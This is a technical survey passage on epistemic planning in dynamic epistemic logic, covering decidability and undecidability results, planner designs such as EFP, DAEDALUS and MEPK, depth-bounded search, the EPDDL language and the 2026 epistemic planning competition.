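3. **Computation step.** Each rule becomes two actions, one for each value of the marker. Product update with the right action changes the chain as the machine would change its tape.
4. **Goal.** The goal is that some path leads to a world where the machine has stopped.

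Take the rule "in state q, reading 0, write 1, move right and go into state r", and suppose A's links lead to the right. The action has four events.

| Event | Main precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | ¬q ∧ B_A ¬q | None |
| Write | q ∧ 0 | The symbol becomes 1, and the head leaves |
| Move | ¬q ∧ ¬B_A ¬q | The head arrives, in state r |
| Extend | q ∧ 0 ∧ B_A q | The copy becomes a blank cell with the head on it, in state r |

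Formulas with the belief operator can test the neighbouring cell. A's links join the head's cell only to the cell on its right, so ¬B_A ¬q can be true only at those two cells. If there is no cell on the right, B_A q is true at the head's cell, and the update makes a new cell.

Suppose the tape reads 1, 0 and the head is on the second cell. The structure has two worlds, joined by B's links. The first world pairs with "keep". The second world pairs with both "write" and "extend", so it becomes two worlds joined by A's links. The tape now reads 1, 1, blank, with the head on the blank cell in state r.

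The other actions do not change the structure. An action written for a different symbol cannot be carried out, because none of its events can occur at the head's world. One written for a different machine state can be carried out, but it only produces an unchanged copy of the structure.

The depth of a formula is the largest number of belief operators nested inside one another, so *heads* has depth 0 and B_A B_C *heads* has depth 2. The proof uses preconditions of depth 1 and actions that change fluents. Two agents are enough if the goal may mention common knowledge. Otherwise, the proof needs a third agent whose links join all the worlds, so that the goal can mention her beliefs instead. All the links are S5, so planning can be undecidable even when nobody ever has a false belief.

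Bolander and Andersen point out that their result may matter less in practice. A planner in a working system usually has a time limit, and a search that eventually finds any plan that exists may be good enough.

### Counting without changing any fluents

Aucher and Bolander proved that planning can be undecidable even if no action changes a fluent. Their proof simulates a two-counter machine, which stores two whole numbers and can add one to a number, subtract one, test whether it is zero and jump to another instruction. Marvin Minsky proved in 1967 that no program can decide, for every such machine, whether it stops.

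The first case has one agent and no conditions on her links. A chain of n + 1 worlds with loops, followed by an end world with no links, represents the number n. In the last section, an agent without links was a fault in the model, but here the missing links mark the end of the number.

To add one to a number, the update makes two copies of the last world that has a loop. In a slightly adapted version of their construction, the event model has four events: f for worlds not linked to the end, g and g′ for the world linked to the end, and z for the end itself. Events f, g and g′ have loops, and links run from f to g, from g to g′ and from g′ to z. Suppose the chain is w₁, w₂, end. The product has the chain (w₁, f), (w₂, g), (w₂, g′), (end, z), which is one world longer. One copy of w₂ can link to the other because w₂ has a loop. To subtract one, the update deletes the end world and the loop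 of the world before it, which becomes the new end.

The length of a third chain stores the number of the current instruction. Each action's precondition checks this length, so only the action for the current instruction can be carried out.

In S5 every world has a loop, so none can mark the end in this way. Aucher and Bolander therefore use two agents and replace each world with a group of three. The agents' links alternate along the chain, and an extra fluent helps give it a direction. This settled whether planning for two agents without common knowledge is decidable, which Bolander and Andersen had left open. The result also covers belief, because every S5 structure is a KD45 structure.

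The results depend on the conditions that the links satisfy.

| Links | One agent | Two or more agents |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | undecidable | undecidable |
| Reflexive | undecidable | undecidable |
| Transitive | undecidable | undecidable |
| Reflexive and transitive | undecidable | undecidable |
| Transitive and Euclidean | decidable | undecidable |
| S5 | decidable | undecidable |

For one agent, the decidability of plan existence depends on the Euclidean condition. If her links are both Euclidean and transitive, every formula about her beliefs is equivalent to one of depth 1, so there are only finitely many states up to bisimilarity.

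### The depth of preconditions and effects

Bolander and colleagues classified planning tasks for several agents by the depth of the actions' preconditions and by whether they change fluents. They left one case open, which Achilleos settled in 2026.

| Depth of preconditions | No fluent changes | New fluent values depend only on fluents | New fluent values may depend on beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
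| 0 | decidable, PSPACE-complete | decidable | undecidable |
| 1 | undecidable, open until 2026 | undecidable | undecidable |
| 2 or more | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

Individual tasks in an undecidable class may still be easy. In the coin plan from mA+, A opens the box. Opening it changes a fluent and has a precondition of depth 1, that A believes she has the key, so the planning task belongs to an undecidable class. This does not show that planning in mA+ is undecidable, because all mA+ event models follow a few templates.

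Once actions can change fluents, a belief in a precondition is as hard to handle as a belief in an effect. If an action requires B_A *heads*, one can first record that formula's truth value at every world in a new fluent, as Kooi did for announced formulas, and then use the fluent as the precondition. A similar construction replaces beliefs in effects with beliefs in preconditions. Nested beliefs take one step for each level, so depths greater than 1 make the problem no harder.

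In the first column, actions cannot store anything in fluents. Aucher and Bolander's preconditions become deeper as the machine's program gets longer. According to Bolander and colleagues, Charrier and co-authors gave each instruction its own fluent and so reduced the depth to 2.

#### Three fixed actions

The plan existence problem can be undecidable even when the actions and the goal are fixed and only the initial state varies. Bolander and colleagues describe a 2018 proof of this by Lê Cong and co-authors that uses two agents, S5 links, six fluents and three actions.

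The proof simulates a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change at once, each according to its own symbol and those of its two neighbours. As in Bolander and Andersen's proof, the cells are a chain of worlds with alternating links, so that formulas of depth 1 can test the neighbours' symbols. One action changes the whole row, and the other two shift it left or right. The goal is for a certain pattern to appear, starting at the actual world. Five fluents encode the automaton's 18 symbols, and the sixth distinguishes alternate cells.

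#### When conditions mention only fluents

The preconditions and effects in the generals' task depend only on fluents, so the task is in a decidable class even though its states grow without limit. The proof that Bolander and colleagues present treats each world after n updates as an original world followed by n events. Whether another event can occur depends only on the current values of the fluents, and these values have finitely many combinations.

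A finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of internal states that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, can therefore check whether a sequence is a world. Another automaton can check whether an agent has a link between two sequences of equal length by comparing them symbol by symbol. For any goal about individual beliefs, one can use these to build an automaton that accepts exactly the plans for that goal. If it accepts no sequence, there is no plan. One can also use it to find a shortest plan or to check whether there are infinitely many.

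### When neither order nor many repetitions matter

If preconditions mention only fluents and no action changes a fluent, planning is even simpler. A plan can then be described by how many times each action occurs, and repeating each action is useful only up to a limit.

Suppose one action is followed by another. Each world in the result has the form (w, e, f), where w satisfies the preconditions of both e and f. The first action changes no fluents, so it cannot affect whether f's precondition is true at w. Reversing the order therefore gives a world (w, f, e) under the same conditions. The links also match, since each requires a link between the original worlds and a link in each event model. The two results differ only in the names of their worlds.

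Suppose the goal has depth d and an action with |E| events occurs k times. Each world in the result includes one event for each repetition, and at the actual world these are all the actual event. Following a link moves each repetition to some linked event, so the repetitions split into at most |E| groups after one link and at most |E|ᵈ after d links. The preconditions a world must satisfy depend on which groups are non-empty, but not on how many repetitions each contains.

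If k is at least |E|ᵈ, one more repetition makes no difference to the goal. At each link, the largest part of a group contains at least 1/|E| of its repetitions. If we always choose that part, at least one repetition is left after d links. The extra repetition can go with this one at every link without creating a new group. Similarly, starting from k + 1 repetitions, we can remove one without emptying a group. No formula of depth d can therefore distinguish k repetitions from k + 1, so no action needs to occur more than |E|ᵈ times. (Bolander and colleagues state the limit using the size of the whole event model, which is larger.)

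The harder task with A and C has a goal of depth 2. Each whisper has two events, so it needs to occur at most four times. The loudspeaker announcement has one event, so it needs to occur at most once. This leaves 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 combinations to check instead of infinitely many sequences of actions.

Bolander and Andersen cite a result by Sadzik that repeated updates of this kind can produce structures of any size, even after merging bisimilar worlds. The search is still finite because a goal of depth d depends only on worlds within d links of the actual world.

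*Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber, 2015) showed that exponential memory is enough to solve this problem. Later work reduced this to polynomial memory with a method that guesses how often each action occurs and checks the goal without building the whole structure.

### What changes with one belief in a precondition

In an example from Bolander and colleagues, Anne has an even number and Bill an odd one, both between 0 and 6. They know the numbers are consecutive. Anne has 2 and Bill has 1. Each may announce only "I know your number" or "I don't know your number", and the goal is for each to know the other's number.

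The six worlds, written with Anne's number first, are 0–1, 2–1, 2–3, 4–3, 4–5 and 6–5. Anne says she does not know Bill's number, which deletes 0–1 and 6–5. Bill then says he knows hers, which deletes 2–3 and 4–3. In the two remaining worlds, each knows the other's number. The opposite order is impossible because Bill considers 0 possible for Anne at the start, so he cannot truthfully say that he knows her number. These preconditions have depth 1, and the order of the actions now matters. Repetition can matter too, as when the muddy children remained silent for a second time.

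Losing these two simplifications does not prove that planning is undecidable. In 2020 Bolander and colleagues proved it undecidable only for tasks that may combine public announcements of depth 1 with actions that change fluents and mention only fluents. If an action requires B_A *heads*, one can copy each world and make a new fluent true in one copy and false in the other. A public announcement then deletes every copy in which the new fluent does not match B_A *heads*, so the fluent can replace B_A *heads* as the precondition. This method needs changes to fluents, so the case without such changes remained open.

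*An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) proves that this case is undecidable too. The proof starts from Post's correspondence problem. Each block in a finite set has one string of 0s and 1s on top and another below, and the problem is to decide whether some sequence of blocks, with repeats allowed, gives the same string on top as below. No program can decide this for every set of blocks.

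Suppose the first block has 0 on top and 01 below, and the second has 10 on top and 0 below. Placing them side by side in that order gives 010 on both the top and the bottom. The corresponding plan has two stages.

1. Two branches lead from the actual world, one for the top string and one for the bottom string. Each block has an action that adds its symbols to both branches. Here, the plan adds the first block and then the second.
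2. Another action ends the building stage. The remaining actions each remove a 0 or a 1 from the ends of both branches. Here, the plan removes 0, then 1, then 0.

The branches grow because each ends in a group of worlds with links back into the group, which provide copies of whatever symbols come next. If an action is applied to remove a symbol that is not at the end of both branches, it leaves a permanent mark of failure. The goal is met when the plan has used at least one block, both branches are empty and there is no such mark. A plan therefore exists exactly when some sequence of blocks has matching strings.

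The preconditions have depth 1 because extra worlds linked to the branches show where each branch ends and whether building has finished. A precondition can refer to these worlds, which are one link away, instead of describing a whole branch.

Achilleos's proof fills the last gap in the table. His result holds for two or more agents under any of the usual conditions on links, including S5. For one agent, it holds when links are reflexive and also transitive or symmetric, and under weaker conditions. If a single agent's links are Euclidean, planning is decidable. But the actions in his proof depend on the blocks, so it does not give one fixed set of actions like the one from 2018.

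### Other ways to restore decidability

One way is to allow only actions whose events have mutually exclusive preconditions. Bolander and colleagues call such actions separable. At most one event can then occur at each world, so the structure never grows. Public announcements are separable, and so is A looking into the box while everyone watches. The whisper is not, because at h both the message and nothing happening are possible. With separable actions, plan existence is PSPACE-complete, or NP-complete if no action changes a fluent. (NP problems are those where a computer can check a suitable proof of a positive answer in polynomial time.)

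Another way is to limit the length of the plan. A program can then try every sequence up to the limit, whatever the preconditions. This problem is also PSPACE-complete if the limit is written in unary, so that a limit of 1,000 actions adds 1,000 symbols to the input.

In *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning*, Burigana and colleagues (2023) restrict the logic instead of the actions. They add a commutativity axiom to S5, under which B_A B_B φ implies B_B B_A φ for every pair of agents A and B. On the graph, if B's link followed by A's leads from one world to another, then A's link followed by B's must lead there too.

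The generals violate this axiom after their first message. From the actual world, following A's link and then B's leads to the world where A never decided to attack, but following B's link and then A's does not. The axiom fails in the same way for any chain of three distinct worlds in which the first link belongs only to A and the second only to B, so it rules out the chains that the undecidability proofs use as memory.

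It also limits how far apart worlds can be. We can reorder any path so that all of A's links come first, then all of B's and so on, and transitivity reduces each agent's links to one. With two agents, any world reachable by a path can therefore be reached in two links, so common knowledge of φ is equivalent to B_A B_B φ, although in general no formula about individual beliefs can express common knowledge.

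Short paths do not by themselves make the search finite, so a proof of decidability has to use more than path length. An example is a square grid of worlds in which A's links join worlds in the same row and B's join worlds in the same column. The axiom holds for a grid of any size, and two suitably placed fluents can make every world different from every other.

The axiom also excludes some familiar examples. In the muddy children puzzle, it holds until the father's announcement removes the world ccc. After that, the third child's link followed by the second child's still leads from cmc to ccm, but the opposite order no longer does, because it would pass through ccc. The logic includes S5, so it cannot represent the whisper.

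## Planning programs: keeping the structures small enough to search

A program that plans with Kripke structures usually searches until it finds a plan or runs out of time. How far it gets depends on how many structures it has to examine and how large they are. Burigana (2025), in *Epistemic Planning*, notes that checking whether the search has reached a structure before also takes a lot of computation.

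Besides an update operator, the program therefore needs an initial structure, a way to shrink and compare structures, and a rule for choosing which structure to expand next.

### Building the initial structure

Modellers prefer describing the initial state in sentences to drawing a graph, but most descriptions fit infinitely many graphs. For example, "The coin lies heads up and A does not know it" does not specify what B believes about A, what C believes about B's belief, and so on. In the generals' example, *dawn* is true after any number of trips, and no two of the resulting states are bisimilar, so even the description "*dawn* is true" has infinitely many models that differ in some belief.

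For this reason, mA+ has a restricted class of initial descriptions, known as definite. They describe S5 structures and may contain only the following statements, where φ mentions only fluents:

- φ is true;
- it is common belief that agent a believes φ;
- it is common belief that a knows whether φ is true;
- it is common belief that a does not know whether φ is true.

The coin example shows why this helps. Suppose *heads* is the only fluent, and for each agent it is common belief either that she knows which side is up or that she does not. From a heads world, an agent who knows has links only to heads worlds, including itself, while an agent who does not know has links to both heads and tails worlds. All heads worlds are therefore bisimilar, as are all tails worlds, so merging leaves at most two worlds. If the description does not specify which side is up, there may be two possible initial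 states, but not infinitely many.

With several fluents, the description must also specify how they are related. For example, A may not know whether a lamp is on or whether a fan is on, but still be sure that they are either both on or both off.

A program can build the structure by starting with as much ignorance as the description allows and then removing links:

1. Create one world for each combination of fluent values that fits what is common belief.
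2. Give every agent links between all the worlds.
3. If it is common belief that a knows whether φ, cut her links between worlds that differ on φ.
4. Mark a world that fits the remaining facts as actual, and check the statements about what agents do not know.

The fluents *heads* and *opened* have four combinations of truth values. If it is common belief that the box is closed, two combinations remain, and A, B and C have 12 links in total, as in M₁. If it is also common belief that A knows which side is up, step 3 cuts two of her links and produces M₂.

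No definite description yields M₃, because C has a false belief there and S5 does not allow false beliefs. The modeller has to supply such a structure as a graph or start the plan earlier, before an action that C misses.

#### Whose plan it is

An agent who plans for herself may not know which world is actual, so Burigana and Fabiano also allow several marked worlds. In a "local" state for agent A, A's links from marked worlds lead only to marked worlds, and a formula is true in the state only if it is true at every marked world.

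In A's local version of M₁, both h and t are marked. She can plan to look into the box, since that is possible in both worlds, and be sure that she will then know which side is up. She cannot plan to announce *heads* truthfully, because the announcement is impossible at t. If her later actions depend on what she sees, a single sequence of actions is not enough. Burigana describes planners that instead return a tree that branches on sensing results, or a policy that assigns an action to each state.

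### Merging duplicate worlds

The basic way to shrink a structure is bisimulation contraction, which merges all bisimilar worlds. The standard algorithm, partition refinement, starts with large groups of worlds and splits them until no group contains worlds that can be told apart.

In the earlier example action, A may have looked into the box and B cannot tell. Applying this action twice to M₁, with only A and B as agents, gives eight worlds and 74 links, of which 64 belong to B.

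| What the algorithm compares | Resulting groups |
|---|---|
| Fluents | 4 heads worlds; 4 tails worlds |
| Groups that each agent's links reach | 3 heads worlds where A looked; 1 where she did not; 3 tails worlds where A looked; 1 where she did not |
| The same again, with the new groups | No further split |

The second round splits the heads worlds because A's links reach only heads worlds if she looked at least once, but reach both groups if she never looked. B's links reach both groups from every world, so they cause no split. Each final group becomes one world, and the contracted structure has four worlds and 22 links.

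Contracting between updates is safe because applying the same product update to two bisimilar states gives bisimilar results. It also lets the program detect repeated states. If the action occurs a third time, contraction produces the same four worlds again, and the program can abandon that branch.

However, the program must detect when it reaches a state it has already visited. Two contracted graphs may be the same apart from the names of their worlds, and testing each new graph for bisimilarity against every earlier one is slow. Burigana describes a solution that Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann published in 2021. Their algorithm numbers the groups in a fixed order and identifies each world by its true fluents and, for each agent, the numbers of the groups that the world's links reach. The group numbers then become the names of the contracted worlds. Bisimilar states therefore have identical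 graphs, so the program only has to look for an exact match.

#### EFP and possibilities

Le, Fabiano and colleagues (2018) built two early planners for actions of the kind that mA+ and its successor mA* describe. EFP uses breadth-first search, trying all shorter plans before longer ones, while PG-EFP uses estimates to guide the search. Both allow beliefs nested to any depth, as well as common knowledge.

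*EFP 2.0* (Fabiano, Burigana and colleagues, 2020) describes the next version, which came in two forms. One keeps Kripke structures but contracts them and checks for states it has already visited. The other replaces them with objects called possibilities. A possibility specifies a truth value for each fluent and, for each agent, the set of possibilities that she considers open. It corresponds to a world together with everything reachable from it.

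After someone whispers *heads* to A and B notices nothing, the state is the possibility x in this table.

| Possibility | *heads* | Open to A | Open to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | true | x | y, z |
| y | true | y, z | y, z |
| z | false | y, z | y, z |

Before the whisper, the state was y. The update leaves y and z unchanged and adds only x, so the program can reuse what it has stored instead of copying it. A second whisper produces the description of x again.

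The definition is circular because x belongs to the set of possibilities open to A at x. Such sets cannot exist in ordinary set theory, so possibilities require a version that allows them and in which every system of descriptions like this one has exactly one solution. Bisimilar states then correspond to the same possibility, but a program must still compare states to detect whether two descriptions have the same solution.

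Burigana (2023) gives a semantics based on possibilities that is equivalent to the usual Kripke semantics but on average needed less space and time. According to Burigana, EFP 2.0 outperformed the first EFP, and the version with possibilities did especially well.

### Limiting the depth of reasoning

Contraction preserves every belief, including those nested far more deeply than a goal could require. The method in *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Burigana and Montali, 2024) preserves only formulas up to a chosen nesting depth b.

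Two worlds are 0-bisimilar if the same fluents are true in both. They are (b + 1)-bisimilar if, in addition, for every link from either world, the other has a link for the same agent, and the two links lead to b-bisimilar worlds. Two states are b-bisimilar exactly when they agree on all formulas of depth b or less.

In the two generals problem, suppose *dawn* is the only fluent and b is 2. After n successful trips, the world where *dawn* is false is n + 1 links away. Once n is at least 2, a formula of depth 2 cannot reach that world, so the whole chain is 2-bisimilar to a single world with a loop for each general. This merges all the states from the second trip onwards, which an ordinary search would treat as different.

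That single world would wrongly make the attack common knowledge, so the program must record the depth to which each state is guaranteed accurate. Suppose a state is guaranteed accurate to depth b, and an action has preconditions or effects of depth d. To find out which worlds survive, the program has to follow d links out from each world, so the successor is guaranteed accurate only to depth b − d. If that is less than the depth of the goal, the program abandons the branch.

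But if contraction has merged only fully bisimilar worlds, no information is lost and the number does not have to fall. The program records which states are exact in this way and reuses them when it repeats the search with a larger bound.

#### What the search guarantees

The search starts with b equal to the depth of the goal and raises b by one each time the search fails. Bolander and colleagues prove that every plan it returns is correct in the uncontracted structures. They also prove that if a plan of length ℓ exists, and no action has conditions deeper than c, the search finds a plan once b reaches cℓ plus the depth of the goal.

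In the coin plan from mA+, A takes four actions whose conditions have depth at most 1. Suppose the goal, which has depth 3, is that A believes that B believes that A knows which side is up. The program then finds a plan by the time b reaches 4 × 1 + 3 = 7. Because the problem is undecidable, the program may keep raising b forever if a task has no plan.

The search always ends for a fixed b, but its worst-case running time grows extremely fast as b increases. With one fluent and two agents, there are 2 kinds of world at depth 0, 32 at depth 1 and 2⁶⁵ at depth 2. There are 32 at depth 1 because the fluent may be true or false and each agent's links may reach any of four sets of the depth-0 kinds. The bound on the running time is a tower of b + 1 exponentials. Bolander and colleagues show that planning is tractable if one fixes the numbers of agents and fluents, the depths of the goal and the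 actions' conditions, and the length of the plan, but fixing only some of these is not enough.

#### A smaller graph, and a unique one

Earlier planners with bounded depth merged two worlds only if they agreed on all formulas up to depth b. This is stricter than necessary, because at a world k links from the actual one, only formulas up to depth b − k matter. For example, a model for a single agent might be a chain of b + 1 worlds that starts at the actual world, with *heads* true in every world and no link from the last. No two of these worlds agree on all formulas up to depth b, so the older method keeps them all, even though the chain is b-bisimilar to a single *heads* world with a link to itself.

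Bolander and Burigana had already found a contraction that always gives a smallest graph. But when links were equally good, the choice between them depended on the names of the worlds. Two b-bisimilar states could therefore have different contractions, which made visited states hard to recognise. The newer "canonical" contraction describes each world by its fluents and the descriptions of the worlds its links reach, down to the required depth. It chooses between links using a fixed order of these descriptions, so b-bisimilar states always have identical contractions.

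#### How much faster the search becomes

Bolander et al. designed a task called Switches to show the method at its best. An agent has to turn on n switches, each supervised by a different colleague, while everyone else believes nothing has happened. The goal concerns only the switches, so it has depth 0 and each contracted state is a single world. By contrast, an ordinary breadth-first search with full contraction keeps every colleague's outdated view.

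| Switches | Depth-bounded search | Breadth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 9 | 3 minutes | no plan after 30 minutes |

On benchmarks from the literature, the two programs usually examined similar numbers of states, so the gain seems to come mainly from the smaller graphs.

Bolander, Burigana and Montali (2025) then built the method into a planner called DAEDALUS, in the conference version of the same paper. Burigana reports how many tasks each program failed to finish in time.

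| Compared with | Its timeouts | Depth-bounded search |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search with full contraction | 104 | 44 |
| Depth-bounded search without reuse of exact states and related optimisations | 52 | 44 |
| Depth-bounded search with the older smallest-graph contraction | 170 | 44 |
| EFP 2.0 | 125 | 31 |

The comparison with EFP 2.0 covers six of the nine kinds of task. In the third row, with smallest graphs but no unique ones, the depth-bounded program did worse than plain breadth-first search. Small structures evidently help much less if the program cannot quickly detect repeated ones.

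### Choosing which structure to expand next

Breadth-first search treats all unexplored states of the same plan length alike. A heuristic estimates how far each state is from the goal, so the program can expand the most promising one first. PG-EFP took its estimates from a planning graph, a simplified version of the task that is quick to solve. Burigana describes later heuristics for EFP 2.0 that also count how many parts of the goal are already true, and a learned model to pick the best heuristic for each task. The heuristics generally improved on the unguided search, but the planner no longer guaranteed a shortest plan.

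Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2025), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*, train a graph neural network to produce the estimate. Such a network represents each node by a list of numbers and repeatedly updates that list using the lists of neighbouring nodes. Their network also uses the labels on the links, so it can distinguish A's links from B's.

The training data come from depth-first searches, which follow one branch as far as possible before trying another. A goal state gets distance 0, and as the search backtracks, it assigns distances to the states that led there. Each state is a separate example, and a single run can supply tens of thousands. Errors in individual estimates matter little as long as the estimates generally fall as the search approaches a goal.

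The network needs a numerical label for each world, and Briglia and colleagues compared three kinds.

| Label | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A number assigned in order of appearance | Cheapest to compute | The same world can get different numbers in different runs |
| A hash, computed from the true fluents and a counter for repeated copies | The same in every run | Worlds that differ in one fluent get unrelated numbers |
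| One binary digit per fluent, plus the counter | Similar worlds have similar labels | Needs more training data and time |

The hash worked best, even though it obscures which worlds are alike. At first, the network's only input was the state, so its estimates applied only to tasks with the same goal. Briglia and colleagues therefore added nodes describing the goal to the graph. They built the network into a new version of EFP called deep and found that the planner scaled better with it than standard baselines did.

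The program can also shorten the search by abandoning branches that cannot reach the goal. Suppose A believes *heads* and no available action can make her give up that belief. If the goal requires her to believe *tails*, the program can abandon that branch. Burigana calls such a belief "locked". Fang (2025) uses this kind of pruning in MEPK, a planner that stores formulas instead of graphs, and found that it made the planner significantly faster on tasks with irreversible beliefs.

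### A shared language and a competition

Planners have been difficult to compare because most had their own input language and some had none. In January 2026, Burigana and Fabiano published a common language, the Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language (EPDDL). It resembles PDDL, the standard language of classical planning, but covers event models in general.

PDDL divides a task into a domain, which contains the actions, and a problem, which contains the initial state and the goal. EPDDL adds libraries of action types. A's peek into the box, with B watching and C distracted, could be divided up like this:

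| Part | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Action type library | A type of sensing action with an event for each result and one in which nothing happens, and the links for full, partial and oblivious observers |
| Domain | The action itself: A can peek if the box is open, she learns whether the coin lies heads up, and each agent's role depends on whether she is looking |
| Problem | The three agents, the initial structure and A's goal |

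The division keeps the effect of the peek separate from the pattern of who observes what, so someone who adds an action for listening at a door can reuse the same type without drawing another event model. A library of types also defines a class of tasks: those whose actions all belong to its types. This makes it possible to state exactly which tasks a planner accepts if it handles only public announcements and semi-private sensing.

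The International Planning Competition held its first epistemic planning track at a planning conference in Dublin in the summer of 2026, using EPDDL as the input language. According to the website of the International Epistemic Planning Competition, the organisers supplied a toolkit called plank, which translates EPDDL into a simpler format, checks whether a plan is correct and includes a basic breadth-first planner. Programs that do not use Kripke structures could also enter if their makers translated the tasks.

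The track had three levels, according to the International Planning Competition's *Call for Domains*. Tasks at the basic and intermediate levels had to use the official action type libraries, while those at the hard level came with their own. Teams could submit tasks as well as planners. The organisers acknowledged that this gave a team an advantage on its own tasks, but saw it as an incentive to submit good ones.

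*Epistemic Planning Competition @IPC* (Burigana, 2026) gives 30 April as the deadline for final code. The organisers would then run the programs in May and June on tasks the teams had not seen. The number of correct solutions mattered most, then how many tasks a planner could handle, then time and memory. A fast planner that handled only a narrow class of tasks could therefore lose to a slower one that solved more tasks correctly.

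DEPTH ("DEL Epistemic Planner with Tier Heuristics"), by Halim Djerroud of the University of Versailles Saint-Quentin-en-Yvelines (UVSQ), took second place in the first International Epistemic Planning Competition. UVSQ's announcement, *DEPTH récompensé lors de la première International Epistemic Planning Competition (IEPC 2026)*, describes it as a planner based on dynamic epistemic logic with an original heuristic search strategy. The announcement does not name the winner or give any scores, so it does not show how much the heuristics contributed to the result.

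### Planning without Kripke structures

Some planners avoid the graphs by translating beliefs into ordinary fluents and giving the task to a classical planner, which benefits from decades of work on fast search. Burigana compares three such translations.

Kominis and Geffner's method covers world-changing actions that everyone observes, and sensing or announcements that everyone notices but only some agents understand. The translated task is at most quadratically larger than the original, and deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. If no agent has false beliefs at the start, these restrictions also prevent any from arising later, because the corresponding event models are S5.

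Muise and colleagues also allow private actions. They represent a state as a set of belief literals, such as B_C ¬*heads* or B_A ¬B_B *heads*, nested up to a fixed depth. Each literal becomes a fluent for the classical planner. With one coin and three agents, there are 6 basic beliefs, because each agent may believe *heads* or believe ¬*heads*. There are 36 beliefs about those beliefs and 216 at the next level, unless the translation merges equivalent ones. This growth helps explain why their planner beat EFP 2.0 on smaller tasks but did worse on those that required deeper reasoning.

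Belief literals cannot contain "or", which excludes some simple beliefs. After A looks into the box while B watches, B believes that A knows which side is up: B_B (B_A *heads* ∨ B_A ¬*heads*). No set of literals expresses this, because B believes neither that A believes *heads* nor that A believes ¬*heads*.

Cooper and colleagues start from a different relation, "agent a sees whether φ". In their language, "A sees whether the coin lies heads up" and "B sees whether A sees this" are both basic facts. If both are true, B knows that A knows which side is up, and the language can express this without "or". A further operator for joint seeing expresses common knowledge. Burigana ranks this language as more expressive than Muise and colleagues' because it has common knowledge and parallel actions. However, it defines "a believes φ" as "φ is true and a sees whether φ", so it cannot express false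 beliefs, while the language of belief literals can.

Another alternative is to use justified perspectives, where the planner records what each agent has seen and assumes that she still believes the last value she saw. In the Sally-Anne story, Sally last saw the marble in the basket, so she believes it is there. To work out what Anne thinks Sally believes, the planner considers what Anne saw Sally see. This method can represent false beliefs nested to any depth without a graph. But a perspective assigns values to individual fluents, so it cannot naturally represent the belief that a lamp and a fan are either both on or both off.

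MEPK is less restricted. It can represent a state with any formula about belief, including common knowledge, and it converts the formula into a normal form that makes states easier to compare. This conversion can make a formula exponentially longer, and MEPK was slower than the planners based on translation.

#### False beliefs in a planner

EFP, its successors, DAEDALUS, MEPK and the planner by Muise and colleagues can all represent false beliefs. The Switches task depends on such beliefs, since most of the agents believe that no switch has changed.

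Correcting false beliefs is easier for programs that store formulas. To record in M₃ that C has seen heads, a planner with belief literals deletes B_C ¬*heads* and adds B_C *heads*, much as a classical planner deletes and adds facts when it moves a block. MEPK changes its formulas by belief revision and update. The ordinary product update has no step for revising beliefs, so in a planner that uses it, C loses all her links when she looks.

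This can also make the planner return a bad plan. Suppose the goal in M₃ is that C believes *heads*. Once she has no links, B_C *heads* is true, so the search reports success. The modeller can exclude this plan by adding to the goal that C does not believe ¬*heads*. The program then rejects the look as a solution, but it still cannot represent what C would learn from it. Fabiano's doctoral thesis, which covers the EFP planners, addresses inconsistent beliefs, trust and lies with a revised update rule for possibilities.
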